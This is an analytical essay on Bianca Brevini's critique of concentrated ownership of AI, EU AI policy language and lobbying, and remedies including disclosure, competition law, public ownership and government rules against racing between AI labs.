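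Brevini argues that together these myths about AI legitimise super capitalism. If AI will repair the damage capitalism has done, including inequality and climate change, nobody has to change the economy. If AI is coming anyway, resistance looks pointless. If machines will outperform people, it seems natural for workers to adapt to the machines. The public then stops asking who owns AI and whom it serves. When someone does ask, officials treat it as a question of ethics, which in her view does not address the underlying inequalities.

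Brevini goes too far when she says that this language makes it "impossible to think of alternative paths". The White Paper she read also proposed legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI, and in 2024 the EU passed a binding AI Act. She could reply with the narrower, better claim that the Act regulates how people use AI but does not change who owns it.

Oleart and Flores Moleón reach a similar conclusion with a more explicit method. They examined the expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, the AI Act and a 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. They coded each text for eight features, such as the future it presents as desirable, the risks it names and the people it makes responsible. They conclude that the EU presents AI as inevitable and generally good. The Act never names the big technology companies, and the voluntary code has companies assess and document their own risks under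 the supervision of the EU's AI Office.

They also say that the Act ignores AI's material costs. This is too strong, because the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use. But they are right that it contains little about the people who label training data.

Brevini quotes a passage about "human flourishing" from the 2019 guidelines as an example of myth. Oleart and Flores Moleón consider the same guidelines the most thoughtful of their three texts because the guidelines address environmental harm, invite public participation and warn against treating ethics as box-ticking. They read EU policy as becoming more technical and friendlier to industry over time. Their agreement with Brevini on the larger point gives it some support, but all three scholars start from similar criticisms of capitalism and of faith in technology.

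### Does similar language show influence?

Neither study systematically compares the EU's texts with what companies were writing, so neither can show that the language came from industry. Brevini supports the inference with evidence of lobbying and of the expert group's membership. Industry had 23 members, universities 19 and civil society 10, so industry was the largest bloc but not a majority. Zhu (2022), who reviewed the whole collection, wanted more about how regulation and control work in practice, which this part of Brevini's argument lacks.

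Officials and companies may sound alike for other reasons. Both may be borrowing from the same sources, such as a 2018 World Economic Forum report that Brevini quotes in the interview as a prime example of AI presented as a "magic wand". Officials who fear falling behind the United States and China have their own reason to sound urgent. Companies may also copy officials, since calling a product "trustworthy" could help a firm win European customers.

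Following a single request would be more convincing. If a company asked for an exemption in March, and the exemption was missing from the April draft of a law but appeared in the May draft in nearly the same words, shared vocabulary would not explain the change.

LobbyControl and another watchdog, Corporate Europe Observatory, have tried something similar with the Digital Omnibus, a package proposed in November 2025 to loosen EU rules on data and AI. They report that it closely matches the technology industry's demands. They also counted 138 participants at five Commission workshops, including 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. This is better evidence of influence than shared use of the word "revolution". But both groups campaign against the package, and a fair test would also include the demands the Commission refused. Meta, for example, complained that the package "falls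 significantly short".

### Better AI and the question of ownership

In the Syllabus interview, which Morozov helped conduct, Brevini says that "monopolies are governing everything that happens with AI". That is too strong if a monopoly means a single seller. Oleart and Flores Moleón list eight American companies, including Google and Anthropic, and mention Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Brevini's argument works just as well with the claim that a few companies dominate, which is easier to defend.

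In the interview, given in the early days of GPT-4, she also doubts that chatbots are accurate enough to help with climate change. She says ChatGPT tends to make things up and asks how anyone can trust its forecasts without knowing what data it was trained on. Her doubts are out of date as a general judgement of what AI can do. By December 2026, AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, with computer-checked proofs, and it often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Models still make mistakes, and skill at proofs does not guarantee a good rainfall forecast. Her complaint about secret training data also still applies, because outsiders may find even an accurate system hard to check.

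Her claim about who benefits from AI does not depend on these doubts. If an AI system managed a city's water supply perfectly, the city would still need to know what the owner could charge, whether the city could switch to another system, and who would choose between farms and homes in a drought. The better the system worked, the more the city would lose by giving it up, and the more the owner could ask for. Brevini's argument about Digital Lords is therefore stronger if the technology works, because controlling chatbots as poor as she suggested would bring little power.

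The same is true of technological myths, which can be accurate about the technology itself. AI may well help to cure diseases, as the Commission hoped, but that does not mean a handful of companies has to own it.

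## What the argument means for governing AI

If a company earns rent because it owns what others need, the most direct remedy is to change the owner. Brevini argues for this in *Q&A*, an interview with Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. She says that Europe should take digital infrastructure from the Digital Lords and make it public. The interview is undated, but it dates from about the start of October 2025, because the reporter writes that the US energy secretary had spoken to Reuters about coal plants "last week", and Reuters' *US urges utilities to keep coal-fired plants running as AI demand booms* (2025) gives the date of that conversation as 25 September.

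### What Brevini proposes

Her precedent for public ownership is the BBC. She says Britain protected radio and television from the market because people thought them too important to leave to it, and she asks why AI should be different. The BBC's history supports her case more than she mentions, since it began in 1922 as a private company owned by makers of radio sets and the government turned it into a public corporation in 1927. But Amazon would fight much harder to keep its data centres, because it is a foreign company whose profits depend on its cloud business, while the early BBC was small, young and British, and its owners mainly wanted to sell radios.

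Brevini also wants companies to account for AI's environmental impact along the whole supply chain. In her January 2026 article, she divides the chain into mining, the energy use and carbon emissions of running AI, and electronic waste. A company that reports only the electricity its data centres use can look clean because it leaves out the mines and waste dumps in other countries.

Her remaining proposal is to choose which uses of AI are worth the harm they cause. She contrasts better medical diagnoses with turning a résumé into a poem. In the article she cites a 2021 UNESCO recommendation against using AI systems that do disproportionate harm to the environment. Nobody can apply that test without the supply-chain accounts, so this proposal depends on their disclosure.

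It is also hard to carry out, because the same model on the same server can write the poem and help with the diagnosis. A government can refuse a data centre water or planning permission, but it cannot easily restrict the centre to helping with diagnoses. A more practical policy would be to charge data centres more for water and power, and help hospitals with the bill. People could still use AI to write poems if they were willing to pay for it.

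Brevini is sometimes more cautious than her call to take over infrastructure suggests. In the interview with The Syllabus, she calls herself "someone who still believes in public service" and says that getting rid of capitalism within seven years seems daunting. She would consider it progress to design technology in the public interest, with the climate emergency at the centre of every decision. She also hopes for a coalition of cities to tackle these problems locally.

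### Is transparency enough?

Brevini had already asked how much disclosure can achieve. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argued that companies use secret algorithms to make decisions about people's reputations and finances, and he treated transparency as the basic value at stake. Brevini and Pasquale then introduced a journal issue on what had happened since the book appeared. In their introduction, *Revisiting the Black Box Society by Rethinking the Political Economy* (2020), they ask whether transparency is a first step towards a fairer use of algorithms, is a demand that companies can easily deflect, or makes matters worse by "rationalizing" control by algorithm.

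Suppose a warehouse publishes the formula that sets each worker's hourly quota. A union could use the formula to bargain for a lower quota, in which case transparency would be a first step. If the workers have no union, the manager can point to the published formula and change nothing. Publishing it may even make the quota harder to challenge, because a number from an equation looks more scientific than one from a supervisor.

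In each case the effect depends on what people can do with the information. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a contributor to the issue, describes workers who must hand over intimate data and cannot review how their employer uses it. Even a right to review it would do little for someone who could not afford to lose the job.

Anthropic's stock market filing, for example, did not change the company's contracts with Amazon, but it gave investors, regulators and rival labs facts they could act on. That is a good reason to require disclosure, even if disclosure is not enough.

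### Four remedies

Disclosure is the mildest of four remedies that bear on Brevini's argument. She does not endorse all of them.

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave alone | Brevini's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What outsiders know about data, contracts and environmental costs | Who owns the infrastructure and sets its price | Endorses it, but asks whether it is enough |
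| Competition law | How many companies compete, and whether one can supply, part-own and compete with another | How much energy AI uses in total | Follows from her criticism of weak antitrust oversight |
| Regulation of models | How companies test models, and which ones they may release | Who owns the models and data centres | Wants limits on wasteful uses; safety rules for models would go further |
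| Public or common ownership | Who receives the income and decides what to build | Whether the new owner governs well | Endorses public ownership of infrastructure |

Competition law could reduce concentration. A court could separate Amazon's cloud business from its shop, or a regulator could make Amazon sell its stake in Anthropic. But this remedy conflicts with Brevini's environmental aims, because competition usually lowers prices, and cheaper AI would probably mean more use of AI, more data centres and more waste. Reducing consumption as well would require a second policy, such as a carbon tax or a limit on water use.

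### Verdegem's AI commons

Brevini does not explain in the interview who would run public AI infrastructure or how. The media scholar Pieter Verdegem offers a more detailed plan in *Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022). He proposes treating AI as a commons, a resource that people hold together and all members of society can use. He draws on Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate in economics who rejected the idea that people inevitably ruin what they share.

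His plan covers data, computing power, skilled staff and ownership. For data, he favours trusts that stand between the people who generate data and the organisations that want it. For example, patients might place their scans in a trust, and a company that wanted to train a diagnostic model on them would apply to it. The trust could allow only that use and ask for a share of the benefits, so the company would no longer set the terms alone.

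Verdegem wants governments to pool money for national or international computing facilities that universities, companies and civic groups could use. He would also give universities and public IT services more money so they could keep experts who now leave for Big Tech. Ownership and control would be collective, perhaps through cooperatives in which several groups have a say. Communities and workers would help decide which work to automate.

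Computing power is harder to share than data, because two hospitals can use the same scans at once but not the same chip. A computing commons therefore needs a rule for who goes first when a cancer researcher and a start-up both want 10,000 chips in March. Verdegem's plan has no such rule, and without one, the best-connected applicants would probably get the most computing power.

Verdegem also doubts that breaking up technology companies would work, since social media platforms are useful because they connect everyone. This is a good objection to splitting up a social network but a poor one to separating AWS from Amazon's shop, because a hospital that rents servers does not need shoppers on the same network. He dismisses competition law too quickly for cloud computing, the part of the industry that matters most to AI.

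### The cost and quality of public AI

The BBC is cheap compared with AI. Its licence fee raises roughly £4 billion a year, while Amazon plans about 40 times that in capital spending for 2026. A government that took over data centres would also have to keep replacing their chips, which soon become outdated. Europe would also still depend on American companies for much of the software and many of the models.

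Compensation could defeat part of the purpose. Suppose a cloud business earns $10 billion a year and will do so indefinitely, and that $4 billion of this is rent. If investors want a return of 5 percent, the business is worth:

$10 billion ÷ 0.05 = $200 billion

Of that price, $80 billion ($4 billion ÷ 0.05) pays for the future rent. A government that bought the business at market value would pay the owners all of that rent in advance. If it then cut the business's charges to remove the rent, it would earn $6 billion on $200 billion, or 3 percent, and taxpayers would bear the difference. Paying less than market value would avoid this, but it would lead to years in court and might frighten off other investors.

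Building new public facilities looks better on this measure, because the government pays for land, chips and power but not for anyone's market position. This favours Verdegem's plan for public investment over Brevini's call to take existing infrastructure. A new facility would start without customers, though, and would need years to match what AWS offers.

Verdegem answers doubts about quality by citing the economist Mariana Mazzucato's research on innovation. Public money supported the technologies behind GPS, touch screens and Siri, and an American science agency helped fund Google's search algorithm. These examples show that governments can pay for excellent research, but they are weaker evidence that governments can run a large service, because companies turned the research into the products people use.

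The BBC is better evidence on that point, because it has run a popular public service for about a century. Since the 1950s it has had commercial rivals, so viewers who disliked its programmes could watch something else. A public cloud would benefit from competition too, because if it were the only cloud and were badly run, its users would have no alternative.

### Moving power to the state

Public ownership would also give governments more control over a technology they can already restrict. Events in the United States in 2026 suggest how a government might use that control. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, predicted that courts would quickly stop any permit system without a basis in statute.

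Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely only after the administration reportedly approved. Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and that "voluntary" had lost its meaning.

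The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

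Secret rules make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. Conner does not report that either has happened and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that outsiders cannot check.

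A stronger state does not necessarily weaken a Digital Lord. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order against Anthropic seems to have followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon may simply have found a real flaw and reported it responsibly, and as a large shareholder it had reason not to damage Anthropic. Still, Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, part-owner, reseller and competitor, and it also seems to have supplied the evidence for the government's order against the company.

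The American government did all this without owning any labs. If it also owned the data centres, it could refuse computing power to a critical newspaper or an opposition party and blame a shortage of chips. Conner wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review of any restriction on a model, and possibly to give itself the power to overrule the president. Public infrastructure would need similar protections, including published rules for allocating computing power and a right of appeal. The BBC's charter is a partial precedent, since it gives the broadcaster formal independence. But ministers still influence the BBC's funding, and a public cloud would need far more funding than the BBC does.

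### Competition and safety

Brevini does not discuss AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or catastrophic accidents caused by AI in her 2026 article or in either interview. Her wish to break the hold of a few companies still matters for safety, because some people who worry about such accidents want the leading companies to cooperate more closely.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together and spend more effort on safety. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming this was an illegal agreement among competitors. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government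 for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work did not need to wait for one.

An invented example shows why a company might not slow down alone. Two labs share a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, each gets $50 billion. If only one races ahead, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each lab that races adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cost each lab $100 billion, which adds $10 billion to each lab's expected losses. The table gives one lab's expected result in billions of dollars.

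| This lab's choice | The other lab slows down | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Race | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

Each lab earns more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and earn $30 billion each, although they would have earned $50 billion each if both had slowed down. An agreement would solve the problem if each lab could trust the other to keep it.

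A merger would also weaken the incentive to race, because a single company that owned both labs would have no rival's customers to win. Government inspectors can watch three labs more closely than thirty. These are serious arguments for having few developers. But a monopolist would consider only its own losses from an accident, and a government that depended on the company would find it hard to punish.

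The subscribers object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask Congress for rules. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has also refused to consider an antitrust exemption, arguing that the companies could collude and stifle competition. For instance, they could agree on safety tests so expensive that no newcomer could pass them, or delay a cheaper product and claim they were being cautious.

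The anti-monopoly side can strengthen its case by pointing out that safety needs a common rule, which need not come from the companies. In the example, suppose a government fines any lab $25 billion for racing. If its rival slows down, a lab now earns $45 billion by racing and $50 billion by slowing down. If its rival races, the lab earns $5 billion by racing and $10 billion by slowing down. Both labs therefore slow down without speaking to each other. The rule also binds newcomers, and voters can remove the politicians who wrote it. Under a private agreement to slow down, the labs would have to police one another, although each could gain by cheating.

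This reply is convincing in principle, but it needs a government willing to act. Huamani reports that Trump rejected the calls for regulation and that his administration wants American labs to outpace Chinese ones. Neither an American fine nor a pact among four American companies would bind Chinese labs. Until governments act, letting labs share only information about dangerous failures seems easier to defend than letting them agree on how fast to develop AI. A warning about a failure helps every lab that receives it, and the labs can keep competing on everything else.

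Brevini's complaint about "the privatisation of public policy" would apply to a pact between companies on the speed of AI development, because a few executives would be making a decision that affects everyone. A limit set by government would not raise the complaint in the same way.

### What the EU's powers leave untouched

The EU has more formal power over AI models than the American government has claimed, and its rules are public. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Amazon, the maximum would be about $21.5 billion based on its 2025 sales, more than a quarter of that year's operating income.

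Amazon would keep the same data centres even after a fine of that size. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, not to the company that rents it the servers. Amazon's Nova models could pass every evaluation without any change to Amazon's stake in Anthropic or its cloud contract with the lab. EU competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat other businesses, can apply to some of these arrangements, but neither is designed to make infrastructure public.

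Ownership also affects whether the Commission can use its powers. *Alberto Alemanno* (Feltri, 2026), a podcast with the EU law professor of that name, starts from the question of whether Europe can regulate Big Tech while relying on it for essential technologies. Banning a model that hospitals and ministries rely on would hurt them too, so the model's owner may doubt that the Commission would do it.

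A public alternative could therefore be useful long before it was big enough to replace Amazon. If it could keep hospitals and tax offices running, the Commission could credibly threaten to restrict a company's model. It would also limit what Amazon could charge those customers, much as the free marketplace in the earlier example lowered the maximum fee. Building it would cost far less than taking over Europe's commercial clouds. Alemanno suggests that Europe could form alliances with countries in the same position, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, and they might share the cost.

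European politicians increasingly talk about "tech sovereignty", which can mean providing public infrastructure or helping European companies grow. Green European Journal's *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), an interview with Cecilia Rikap, opens by warning that the push for sovereignty can succeed only if it starts with democratic choice. European courts could control a private European cloud company more easily than an American one, but the European company could charge its customers rent just as easily if they had no alternative.
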